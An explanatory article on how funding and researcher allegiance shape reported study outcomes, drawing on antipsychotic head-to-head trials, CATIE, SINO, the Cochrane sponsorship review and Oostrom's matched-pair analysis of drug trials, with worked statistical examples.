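# Researcher allegiance and sponsorship effects on study outcomes

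## How a preference can enter a study's result

People who compare treatments, programmes or methods often have a stake in the result. A company may be paying for the study, or the investigator may have spent a career on one side of the comparison. In many fields, published results tend to favour the funder's product or the method the investigator already preferred. For example, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, counted the trials that compared two antidepressants, Wyeth's Effexor and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to settle anything, but similar gaps are common enough to need explaining, and they can arise without anyone inventing data.

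Oostrom defines a sponsorship effect as the difference in a product's reported performance between studies that its maker funds and comparable studies that others fund. The studies must be comparable because companies may choose which drugs to test. If a company pays mostly for trials of its best drugs, those drugs will win more often than the average drug in a publicly funded trial, even if the funding has no effect on any trial's result. Oostrom therefore compares trials of the same drug against the same competitor.

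Researcher allegiance is an investigator's prior preference for one of the treatments, programmes or methods in a comparison. A psychologist who has taught one kind of therapy for twenty years and now tests it against another has an allegiance, regardless of who pays for the trial.

The term conflict of interest describes a person's situation. Medical guidelines still quote the definition that a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*: circumstances in which a secondary interest risks unduly influencing judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as the welfare of patients or a correct answer to a research question. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students, most of which are legitimate in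 their place. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orthopaedic surgeon who owns stock in a company that makes hip prostheses. The surgeon has a conflict of interest when writing a guideline on arthritis of the hip, but not when reviewing a manuscript on diabetic foot ulcers.

By this definition, the surgeon has a conflict even if the guideline turns out to be flawless. The committee defined it this way because outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and because a secondary interest can sway people without their being aware of it. The committee did not consider money more corrupting than ambition or friendship, but rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate. Researchers still dispute whether a belief can be a conflict of interest at all. Knowing of a conflict or an allegiance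 gives a reader reason to examine a result more closely, but it is not evidence that the result is wrong.

### Four stages at which a preference can act

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols for randomised trials, states that an interested party can influence a trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. This influence need not be intentional. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis of humanistic psychotherapy, describes allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and warns against reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

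A sponsor's preference can enter a study through its design, before any patient enrols. Suppose a company tests its new sleeping pill against an older drug, which it gives at half the usual dose. The company assigns patients at random, measures their sleep accurately and publishes everything. The new pill wins, but the trial shows only that it beats half a dose of its rival. Random assignment makes the patient groups comparable, but it doesn't correct the low dose. Oostrom found that psychiatric drug companies tended to test their products against less effective competitors. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* points out that commercial interests can also shape the research question and the choice of outcomes.

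Once a study is running, a researcher's preference can affect how carefully each treatment is delivered. Imagine a psychologist who has devised a therapy for panic attacks and compares it with relaxation training. She spends three weeks training the therapists who will deliver her therapy and meets them every Friday. The relaxation therapists get a manual and one afternoon of training. Patients who receive her therapy then get more committed and competent treatment, whatever the merit of the therapy itself. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, a review of trials for borderline personality disorder, describes how a researcher's enthusiasm can lead to uneven delivery in this way. In drug trials, blinding (keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives what) gives some protection. Psychotherapy trials cannot be double-blind, as *A systematic appraisal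 of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* notes, because a therapist has to know which therapy to deliver.

Researchers can often defend more than one way of analysing the same data. Suppose a team compares 100 young offenders in a mentoring scheme with 100 who are not in it. Two years later, 40 in each group have reoffended, which suggests the scheme had no effect. But the mentored group committed 90 offences and the other group 120, which suggests it cut crime by a quarter. Criminologists use both measures. A team that expects the scheme to work will easily persuade itself that the number of offences is more telling, while a sceptical team will find reasons to prefer the number of reoffenders. Trying more analyses also makes it more likely that one will produce a positive result by luck. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance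 alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. If a scheme has no effect and a team runs ten unrelated tests, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Reporting can mislead even when every report is accurate. For example, a company runs four trials of a painkiller that works no better than a placebo. On a 100-point pain scale, the differences are +6, +2, −3 and −5, where positive numbers favour the drug, and they average zero. The company publishes only the two favourable trials, so doctors see an average benefit of 4 points. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones. According to the SPIRIT guide, this usually happens because investigators or sponsors never submit the disappointing results, rather than because of journals. A milder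 version is "spin", which *Meta-research matters* (Bero, 2018) defines as reporting practices that make findings look more favourable than they are.

Standard quality checks detect some of these influences better than others. Bero summarises a 75-study review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies reached favourable results more often, yet they were no worse than others at randomisation or follow-up and somewhat better at blinding. Bero infers that the difference probably comes from factors such as unfair comparator doses and unpublished trials. This inference rests on elimination and does not establish how much each factor contributes.

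The effect of funding also seems to depend on how much influence the funder has over the study. The SPIRIT guide cites a review of eight earlier analyses in which industry-funded trials overall did not report significantly larger treatment effects than other trials. But where the company was in a strong position to influence design, conduct or analysis, the reported effects were about 12 per cent more favourable (uncertainty range 3 to 19 per cent).

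### Reading the numbers

Researchers measure these patterns in several ways, and the figures do not translate directly into one another.

An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. If patients finish one treatment with an average depression score of 12 and another with 15, and the standard deviation is 6, the effect size is (15 − 12) / 6 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare trials that used different questionnaires. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the middle patient in the better group does better than about 69 per cent of the other group.

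In the Cochrane review, industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions in the sponsor's favour 1.34 times as often as independently funded studies did. This figure is a risk ratio, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would imply that 67 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones did. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.19 to 1.51. The ratio was 1.27 for favourable results on efficacy and 1.37 for favourable results on harms, but the interval for harms ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. All these ratios compare how often studies favoured the sponsor and don't measure how much better the drugs looked.

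A correlation measures how closely two things move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of variance explained. Suppose four trials compare therapy A with therapy B, two run by investigators who prefer A and two by investigators who prefer B. A's average advantage is 0.2 standard deviations across all four trials, 0.1 in the trials by B's supporters and 0.3 in those by A's.

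| Trial | Investigators prefer | Advantage of A | Squared distance from overall average | Squared distance from own camp's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | A | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Guessing 0.2 for every trial gives squared errors that add up to 0.08. Guessing 0.3 when the investigators prefer A and 0.1 when they prefer B reduces the total to 0.04, so preference accounts for half the variance. To calculate the correlation, we score a preference for A as +1 and for B as −1, multiply each score by that trial's difference from the overall average, and add the products, which gives 0.4. Dividing by √(4 × 0.08), where 4 is the sum of the squared preference scores, gives a correlation of 0.71, and its square is 0.50, or half the variance.

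Real figures are lower. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, found that allegiance explained 12 per cent of the variance in results across 29 comparisons of therapies for post-traumatic stress. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The same finding can sound modest or substantial depending on which number an author reports. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

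### Bias, expertise or a better product

In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) distinguish "allegiance association", the pattern in which researchers' preferred treatments tend to do better, from "allegiance bias", which is one possible cause of that pattern.

The bias explanation is that the preference distorts the result at one or more of the four stages. The expertise explanation is that proponents get better results because they deliver or operate their own product more skilfully. Criminologists call these the "cynical view" and the "high fidelity view". Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object that the choice between them leaves out cases where causation runs the other way. For instance, developers may seek out sites where they can already tell that the local staff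 are competent. The selection explanation also reverses the causation, holding that people fund or prefer products because those products are in fact better. Munder and colleagues call this the "true efficacy hypothesis".

The explanations part company when somebody else repeats the study, and how far they do so depends on who that is.

| Explanation | An outsider with no stake repeats the study | Proponents train the staff who deliver their product; outsiders do the rest | Supporters of the rival product repeat the study |
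|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The advantage shrinks or disappears | The advantage shrinks or disappears | The advantage shrinks and may reverse |
| Expertise | The advantage shrinks | The advantage stays | The advantage shrinks and may reverse |
| Selection | The advantage stays | The advantage stays | The advantage stays |

A repeat by an outsider can therefore count against selection, but it cannot show whether the original result came from bias or skill. The guidance *Adapting interventions to new contexts* mentions a dispute of this sort over the Strengthening Families Programme for Youth, whose early successes independent evaluators failed to reproduce. Differences in delivery and setting might account for the failure, but one critic argues that the original successes came from flexible analysis and reporting. The cause matters to anyone thinking of buying the programme, because better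 training could restore the original advantage only if it came from skill rather than from the analysis.

Several things complicate these predictions. An outsider who copies a flawed design also copies the flaw, so the sleeping pill would still beat half a dose of its rival whoever ran the trial. If a product attracted attention because its early trials went unusually well by chance, later trials will tend to show weaker results even when everyone is honest and equally skilled. Outsiders may also have preferences of their own. Sherman and Strang, who have developed and evaluated crime-prevention programmes, suggest that an independent evaluator may want the "scalp" of a popular programme, or may expect a negative finding to attract more attention.

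Researchers have nevertheless found ways to test selection. Munder and colleagues compared only versions of trauma-focused therapy that they took to be equally effective. If selection were the explanation, the correlation should have been zero, because there was no real difference for researchers' preferences to reflect. They found the 12 per cent instead. This argument depends on the assumption that the therapies really were equally effective. Zimmerman (2021), in *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, assembled 19 pairs of trials in which researchers with opposing allegiances had tested the same therapies for the same disorder. The pattern of results suggested bias in 10 pairs and looked more like a real difference between the therapies in a minority. However, 12 of the 19 pairs were weak matches, and results would also be expected to reverse if each group of researchers delivered its own therapy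 better.

More than one explanation can apply to the same body of research. Oostrom found that drug companies chose to fund the more effective drugs, which fits the selection explanation, but also that the same drugs looked even more effective in trials their own makers funded.

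## Antipsychotic trials in which the sponsor's drug usually won

In the 1990s several companies brought out new drugs for schizophrenia, known as second-generation antipsychotics. Schizophrenia can cause hallucinations and delusions ("positive" symptoms) as well as withdrawal and flattened emotion ("negative" symptoms). The new drugs are less likely than older ones such as haloperidol to cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness, which are called extrapyramidal side effects. As more of these drugs reached the market, their makers paid for head-to-head trials, which compare two active drugs directly, but trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions.

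In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) checked whether trials' conclusions favored the sponsor's drug. They searched MEDLINE, a database of medical journals, and found 146 publications. They discarded 121, mostly reviews, repeat reports of the same trial and laboratory studies, and could not obtain one of the remaining 25. They added thirteen conference presentations, four further publications and one paper in press, for a total of 42 reports. The presentations came only from meetings that team members had attended, so they may not be representative.

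The maker of one of the tested drugs had fully or partly funded 32 of these trials. Two of the reports had no abstract, which left 30 for the main test. The team replaced the drug names in each abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", varying which one was the sponsor's, and blanked out the doses. A psychiatrist and an internist, neither of whom knew who had funded the trials, then scored each abstract from 1 to 6. A 6 meant that the abstract presented the sponsor's drug as the standard treatment for everyone, a 5 that it preferred that drug with some reservation, and a 4 that it presented the drugs as about equal, with minor advantages for the sponsor's. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 expressed the same judgements, in the same order, in favour of the rival.

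The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts, or 90 per cent. The two raters sometimes differed by a point, but they agreed on the winner every time. Among the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review, the sponsor's drug won 19. If each abstract had been equally likely to favour either side, 27 or more wins out of 30 would occur about four times in a million. However, not all 27 wins were clear, because the scale has no midpoint and even a near-tie counted as a win for one side.

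### The same two drugs with different winners

For five pairs of drugs, Heres and colleagues had trials funded by each of the two makers.

| Drugs compared | When the first drug's maker paid | When the second drug's maker paid |
|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine (Lilly) and risperidone (Janssen) | Olanzapine won 5 of 5 | Risperidone won 3 of 4 |
| Olanzapine (Lilly) and clozapine (Novartis) | Olanzapine won 2 of 3 | Clozapine won 1 of 1 |
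| Clozapine (Novartis) and risperidone (Janssen) | Clozapine won 1 of 1 | Risperidone won 1 of 1 |
| Ziprasidone (Pfizer) and olanzapine (Lilly) | Ziprasidone won 1 of 2 | Olanzapine won 2 of 2 |
| Amisulpride (Sanofi-Synthelabo) and olanzapine (Lilly) | Amisulpride won 1 of 1 | Olanzapine won 1 of 1 |

In total, olanzapine won ten of the eleven trials that Lilly funded and two of the eight that its rivals funded. Although most of the cells contain only one or two trials, the pattern is hard to explain by selection. A company may well choose to fund trials of a good drug, but olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone on the same outcome.

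An antipsychotic can be better than a rival drug on one outcome and worse on another. Olanzapine tends to cause weight gain, for instance, so a company whose drug does not can fund a trial that concentrates on weight and be fairly sure that its drug will win. Abstracts from the two drugs' makers could therefore both be accurate, even if each favours its own maker's drug. Heres and colleagues question such trials because they conflict with the "uncertainty principle", which holds that doctors should randomise patients only when there is substantial doubt about which treatment would help them more.

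### Choices that can favour one drug

Two members of the team also read the full reports, looking only for features that could have helped the sponsor's drug. Because of this, and because they knew who had funded each trial, they may have noticed flaws that favored the sponsor more readily than flaws that did not.

They looked closely at dose. By the mid-1990s, studies had shown that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more extrapyramidal side effects without further benefit. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg. Its competitors consistently used more, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. One comparison with ziprasidone excluded 4 mg, by then the recommended dose. Too much risperidone may make a patient stiff and restless, which makes the rival drug look better tolerated. The earliest trials probably began before the dose studies were available, so their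 choice of dose is easier to defend than that of later trials.

Other sponsors set the rival's dose too low. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In some trials of patients whom other drugs had not helped, the average dose of clozapine was below 400 mg, but earlier studies had obtained good results with up to 600 or 900 mg.

Similar problems occur in other fields of medicine. *Problems in the Design and Reporting of Trials of Antifungal Agents Encountered During Meta-analysis* (Johansen and Gøtzsche, 1999) examined trials of Pfizer's antifungal drug fluconazole in cancer patients with weakened immune systems. Most patients were in trials that gave the rival drug, amphotericin B, by mouth, although the body absorbs it poorly that way and doctors normally give it intravenously. Three large trials also combined the results for amphotericin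 B with those for nystatin, which doctors already knew was ineffective for these patients.

The speed of dose increases can also favor one drug. Doctors have to raise the doses of risperidone, clozapine and sertindole in steps, but they can start olanzapine at a full dose. If one drug takes two weeks to reach its working dose in a six-week trial, it has four weeks to show its effect, while the other drug has six. Raising the dose faster would remove that handicap but might cause more side effects. Heres and colleagues suggest that sponsors ask the competitor to propose the dose range and schedule for its own drug, since the manufacturer knows the drug best.

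Entry criteria can bias a comparison even when the doses are fair. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs entered trials against it, so some patients had already taken it without success. Suppose a trial has 100 patients, including 20 whom risperidone has already failed to help, and random assignment puts ten of those 20 in each group of 50. Suppose also that either drug helps 60 per cent of patients who have not tried it before. The new drug then helps 30 of its 50 patients, while risperidone helps 24 of the 40 who are new to it and none of the other ten. The new drug wins by 60 per cent to 48, although the two are equally good for patients who have tried neither. Few reports stated whether the trial had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help.

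Other trials labeled as studies of treatment-resistant schizophrenia also enrolled patients who had stopped an earlier drug because of its side effects. These patients may not be resistant to treatment. If a new drug matches clozapine in such a mixed group, readers may wrongly conclude that it also does so in the patients who most need clozapine.

#### Lenient margins

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an established one by no more than a fixed amount, called the margin. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the difference, and if the unfavourable end of the interval lies within the margin, they declare the new drug non-inferior. A wide margin makes this easier to achieve. It also makes the trial cheaper, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients required.

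In two trials, one against risperidone and one against amisulpride, ziprasidone needed only a little over 60 per cent of its rival's effect to pass, which is a lenient standard. Suppose patients improve by an average of 20 points on the older drug and 17 on the new one, measured on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the standard measure of schizophrenia symptoms. Sixty per cent of 20 is 12, so the margin is 8 points. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 1 point better, the new drug passes because 7 is less than 8, but it would fail with a margin of 4 points.

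The threshold is weaker than it sounds, because patients on placebo also improve. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht, Komossa and colleagues, 2009) cites an average gap of about 10 PANSS points between these drugs and placebo. If the patients in the example would have improved by 10 points on placebo, the older drug accounts for only 10 of their 20 points of improvement. A new drug that just reached the 12-point threshold would account for 2, so it would keep 60 per cent of the total improvement but only 20 per cent of the older drug's own effect.

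The size of a fair margin also depends on how often the outcome occurs. AstraZeneca's SPORTIF V trial compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The investigators expected about 3.1 per cent of patients on warfarin to have a stroke or similar blockage each year and set a margin of 2 percentage points. The actual rate on warfarin was 1.2 per cent, so a rate of 3.2 per cent on ximelagatran, more than two and a half times as high, would still have been within the margin. The observed rate on ximelagatran was 1.6 per cent. Kaul, Diamond and Weintraub (2005) criticised the margin in *Trials and Tribulations of Non-Inferiority*.

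#### Analysis and wording

Trials of memory and attention often use several tests, and each one adds another opportunity for a drug to appear better by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.25 per cent. One research group corrected for multiple testing in two studies but not in a comparable third. Several other reports didn't mention or adequately discuss any correction. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had no agreed standard for making these corrections.

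Researchers must also choose how to handle patients who drop out. One method uses each dropout's last recorded score as their final score, while another analyses only the patients who remain. If patients who do badly tend to leave, the second method makes the drug look better than it is. Heres and colleagues object to reports that emphasise the second analysis when the first shows no significant difference, and cite a conference abstract's claim that sertindole was superior to risperidone. Leucht and colleagues later pooled two blinded trials funded by sertindole's maker and found no significant difference between the drugs.

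The way a trial is reported can also favour the sponsor's drug. Some reports described the drug's good results in detail but mentioned the bad ones only in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Reports on olanzapine sometimes lacked information on sedation and weight gain. The abstract of one trial comparing quetiapine with risperidone gave the statistical significance for extrapyramidal side effects, where the difference favoured the sponsor's drug, but not for the side effects that counted against it. Some teams presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, which could make it look like several independent studies.

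A 12-week trial funded by ziprasidone's maker had several of these problems. It compared ziprasidone with amisulpride in patients with mainly negative symptoms. Amisulpride treats negative symptoms at 50 to 300 mg a day, but positive symptoms need 400 to 800 mg. Patients in the amisulpride group received 100 to 200 mg, and the published report left out positive symptoms, so readers could not tell whether the low dose had left them untreated. This was also one of the two trials with the 60 per cent threshold. Even so, Leucht and colleagues point out that fewer patients dropped out because their treatment wasn't working in the amisulpride group than in the ziprasidone group.

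### Whether these choices produced the results

Heres and colleagues stress that there is no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Proving it would require repeating the same trial without the suspect feature. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think the companies had set out to mislead readers. They also credit industry with large trials, careful data handling and regular audits. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and some were too small to detect a realistic difference.

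The 2009 meta-analysis by Leucht and colleagues, some of whom were on the earlier team, provides a partial check. It pooled symptom scores from 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. They had chosen the outcomes in advance, so the emphasis of a trial's abstract could not affect the result. They found no significant relation between sponsorship and the size of the difference in symptoms, except in trials of clozapine against risperidone. Leaving out the company-funded trials did not change the main findings. In two trials funded by aripiprazole's maker, olanzapine beat aripiprazole by 5 points.

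This suggests that much of the 90 per cent figure came from what the abstracts emphasised. It does not show that the trials were designed fairly. Leucht and colleagues warn that their test for sponsorship had little statistical power, and they had excluded unblinded trials because their earlier work showed that those favoured the sponsor. Their main analysis also covered symptoms and not side effects, which is where an excessive dose of risperidone would cause most of its harm.

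There is some evidence that the dose of clozapine mattered. Clozapine had no clear advantage over risperidone across all the trials, but it was 6.6 points better in the two with average doses above 400 mg. Two trials are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What independent trials found

The US National Institute of Mental Health funded CATIE, a large trial that compared four newer drugs with perphenazine, an inexpensive older one. Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues (2005) reported the results in *Effectiveness of antipsychotic drugs in patients with chronic schizophrenia*. Most patients in every group stopped taking their assigned drug before the trial ended. Patients on olanzapine were the least likely to stop, but they gained more weight and had larger rises in blood sugar and fats. Perphenazine appeared about as effective as quetiapine,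 risperidone and ziprasidone.

CATIE was publicly funded, but some critics still objected to its doses. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, they attributed olanzapine's success to its relatively high dose and argued that patients on quetiapine and ziprasidone had received too little. Some industry ties also remained, since Stroup, one of the investigators, has disclosed consulting fees from both Lilly and Janssen.

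A larger trial, SINO (Schizophrenia in Non-Occidental Participants), compared seven drugs in 3,067 patients at 32 Chinese hospitals. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as independent of industry. A 2018 genetics paper from the same project, *Five novel loci associated with antipsychotic treatment response in patients with schizophrenia*, lists funding from two Chinese government sources, the National Key Technology R&D Program and the National Natural Science Foundation.

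All the SINO patients were in hospital with an acute episode, and each took one drug for six weeks. The staff who rated symptoms did not know which drug a patient was taking. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *Longitudinal trajectory analysis of antipsychotic response in patients with schizophrenia* that the investigators allowed two weeks for raising the dose and used an international consensus on dosing to check that each drug's upper limit was high enough. That check guards against the low caps that some sponsors had imposed on olanzapine and clozapine.

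Symptom scores fell further on olanzapine and risperidone than on aripiprazole, quetiapine or ziprasidone, by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points. About 68 per cent of patients responded to olanzapine, and about the same share to risperidone, according to NEI's *Efficacy and Tolerability of Antipsychotics for Acute Schizophrenia*. Neither drug was significantly better than haloperidol or perphenazine. Freudenreich (2026) notes in *Schizophrenia* that the groups on these two older drugs had only about 250 patients each, compared with about 500 for each newer drug. The trial was therefore less able to detect a modest difference between the older and newer drugs.

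SINO also has weaknesses unrelated to sponsorship. The patients were all 45 or younger and of Han Chinese ancestry, and their doctors knew which drug they were taking. Recruitment ended in 2011, and the investigators had published other analyses of the data long before the main comparison appeared. In one of these analyses, the result depended on the method. The drugs did not differ significantly (p = 0.051) when Dai and colleagues grouped patients by the course of their symptoms over the six weeks, but olanzapine and risperidone did better than most of the others when they counted patients whose symptoms had fallen by more than half at week six.

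Both SINO and the 2009 meta-analysis support Lilly's claim that olanzapine relieves symptoms better than ziprasidone, with a gap of 8.3 points in the meta-analysis. The evidence that olanzapine beats risperidone, as Lilly also claimed, is weaker. The pooled difference was only 1.9 points, which Leucht and colleagues doubt patients would notice, and both drugs were in SINO's leading group. The evidence does not support Janssen's claim that risperidone beats olanzapine at relieving symptoms. Risperidone does cause less weight gain, but 95 per cent of SINO patients taking it developed raised levels of the hormone prolactin, according to Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?*.

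The makers of the weaker drugs had better evidence when they claimed milder side effects. Ziprasidone had among the lowest risks of weight gain in SINO. Only 8 per cent of patients on quetiapine had extrapyramidal symptoms, compared with at least 26 per cent on every other drug except olanzapine, so quetiapine did have the advantage over risperidone that its sponsor had reported in its abstract.

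SINO did not include clozapine or amisulpride. The best recent evidence on them comes from *Comparative efficacy and tolerability of antidopaminergic and muscarinic antipsychotics for acute schizophrenia* (2026), a publicly funded meta-analysis that used 256 double-blind trials for its main outcome. It ranked both drugs, along with olanzapine and risperidone, ahead of at least three others, but confidence in these estimates was only low to moderate.

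## The same drugs tested under different funders

The Cochrane review that Bero summarised, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), covers drugs and medical devices in general, not only antipsychotics. The reviewers combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies with others. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the risk ratio of 1.27 on favourable efficacy results and low for the risk ratio of 1.34 on favourable conclusions. They found no clear difference in harms, but only four papers had data on them, and the reviewers rated the quality of that evidence as very low.

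Industry-funded studies did no worse than other studies on standard risk-of-bias checks, but their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often (95 per cent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Some of the favourable conclusions may therefore reflect the authors' interpretation more than the data.

The reviewers' figures can't establish their conclusion that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, because the two groups of studies often differed in more than their funding. Suppose good drugs get favourable results in 80 per cent of their trials and mediocre drugs in 40 per cent, whoever funds them. If companies run 100 trials, 60 of them on good drugs, they get 48 + 16 = 64 favourable results. If public funders also run 100 trials, but only 25 on good drugs, they get 20 + 30 = 50. The ratio is 1.28, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for efficacy, even though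 funding did not affect the result of any trial.

Companies may also design trials in which a positive result is easier to get. In a survey of three major medical journals described in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024), industry-funded trials more often compared a drug with a placebo, which is usually easier to beat than an established drug. They also more often used a surrogate as the main outcome. A surrogate is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for something patients care about, such as a stroke.

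The 2017 review is still Cochrane's latest on the subject, and its search ended in February 2015. Researchers at Cochrane's Danish centre have since made more closely matched comparisons between company-funded trials and other trials in the same meta-analysis, which pools trials of much the same treatment. They express the difference as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that company-funded trials reported larger benefits. For example, if a treatment multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 0.80 in other trials, a ratio of 0.90 means that it multiplies them by 0.72 in company-funded trials.

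*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight analyses of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. It is the source of the 12 per cent figure in the SPIRIT guide. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06). It was 0.88 in analyses that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial, but 1.06 in analyses of funding alone. The team called for confirmation, which may come from a database of 4,936 trials that its members have helped to build. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of that database, found a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The main results are expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

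Some fields have few independent trials for comparison. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, an analysis of cardiovascular trials, found no relation between industry involvement and effect size. But industry had funded 88 per cent of those trials, which left too few others for a sensitive test.

### Comparing the same pair of drugs

Trials in one meta-analysis may still test a drug against different treatments, so Oostrom compared only trials that tested the same pair of treatments. She started with two large meta-analyses, one of antidepressants and one of antipsychotics, which together contained 732 double-blind trials. She obtained the original reports of 656, and 586 of these had the data she needed. Her main estimate uses the 509 published trials.

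Oostrom classified each arm of a trial (a group of patients on one treatment) as sponsored or unsponsored. An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, had an affiliated author, supplied the data on its website, or was named in the paper's acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statement. When Wyeth alone pays for a comparison of Effexor and Prozac, only the Effexor arm is sponsored.

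In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, for example, Oostrom measured the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually at eight weeks. Where paroxetine was sponsored, 47 per cent of patients responded to it and 31 per cent responded to placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. Where it was not sponsored, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 16 − 2 = 14 points. Comparing the two advantages, rather than the two response rates for paroxetine, accounts for the higher placebo response in the trials where paroxetine was sponsored.

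The paroxetine result is weak evidence on its own because the 2-point figure comes from a single unsponsored arm, compared with 29 sponsored ones, according to Oostrom's *Online Appendix*. Across the five drugs tested against placebo under both kinds of funding, the average effect was 9.5 points, though it was slightly reversed for one of them, amitriptyline. When comparisons between two active drugs are included, the effect favoured the sponsor in 31 of 42 cases.

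Oostrom combined the cases with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. The outcome was each arm's advantage over the placebo, or over the weaker drug if the pair had no placebo. The regression splits this advantage into a baseline for that drug in that pair, a fixed amount added if the arm is sponsored, adjustments for the rating scale and the decade of publication, and unexplained variation.

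Each drug has a separate baseline for each treatment it is compared with. If companies simply fund better drugs, the baselines account for the difference and the bonus stays at zero. Only pairs whose funding varies help estimate the bonus, so the estimate depends on 348 of the 509 trials.

The estimated sponsorship effect was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35 across all arms. These standard deviations measure the spread of results between arms, not between patients, so they are not comparable with ordinary effect sizes. Sponsored arms were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial; the average likelihood was 39 per cent.

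| Trials included | Sponsorship effect | Average advantage | Effect as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Pairs with at least one unsponsored trial | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Pairs with only industry-funded trials | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Antidepressants | 0.22 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.31 | 30% |

The effect was largest where all the trials had industry funding. Oostrom attributes this to rival companies' opposite interests. An academic group comparing Effexor with Prozac has no financial reason to favour either, so the gap between its trial and Wyeth's reflects only Wyeth's interest. If Eli Lilly runs the other trial, the gap reflects both companies' interests. The estimates fit this explanation, but they are imprecise, and the difference between 0.16 and 0.25 could be due to chance.

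Selection also contributed to the difference. Sponsored arms did 0.38 standard deviations better than unsponsored ones when Oostrom ignored which drug was in each arm. The gap fell to 0.18 when she compared each drug only with itself, partly because companies fund the more effective drugs and partly because placebo arms are never sponsored. For the same drug, companies also chose comparison treatments that were 0.13 standard deviations weaker. None of this can explain the remaining 0.17, which comes from trials of the same drug against the same comparison treatment.

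Timing is a more serious concern. Within a pair, sponsored trials appeared about four years earlier on average, and a drug that won approval partly through lucky early results will tend to do worse later. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect to 0.14. It was smaller still, at 0.10, both when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight and when she left out trials from before 1991. The effect remained statistically significant each time, but the lower figures suggest that small and old trials contribute a good deal to the headline estimate.

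### How much trial design explains

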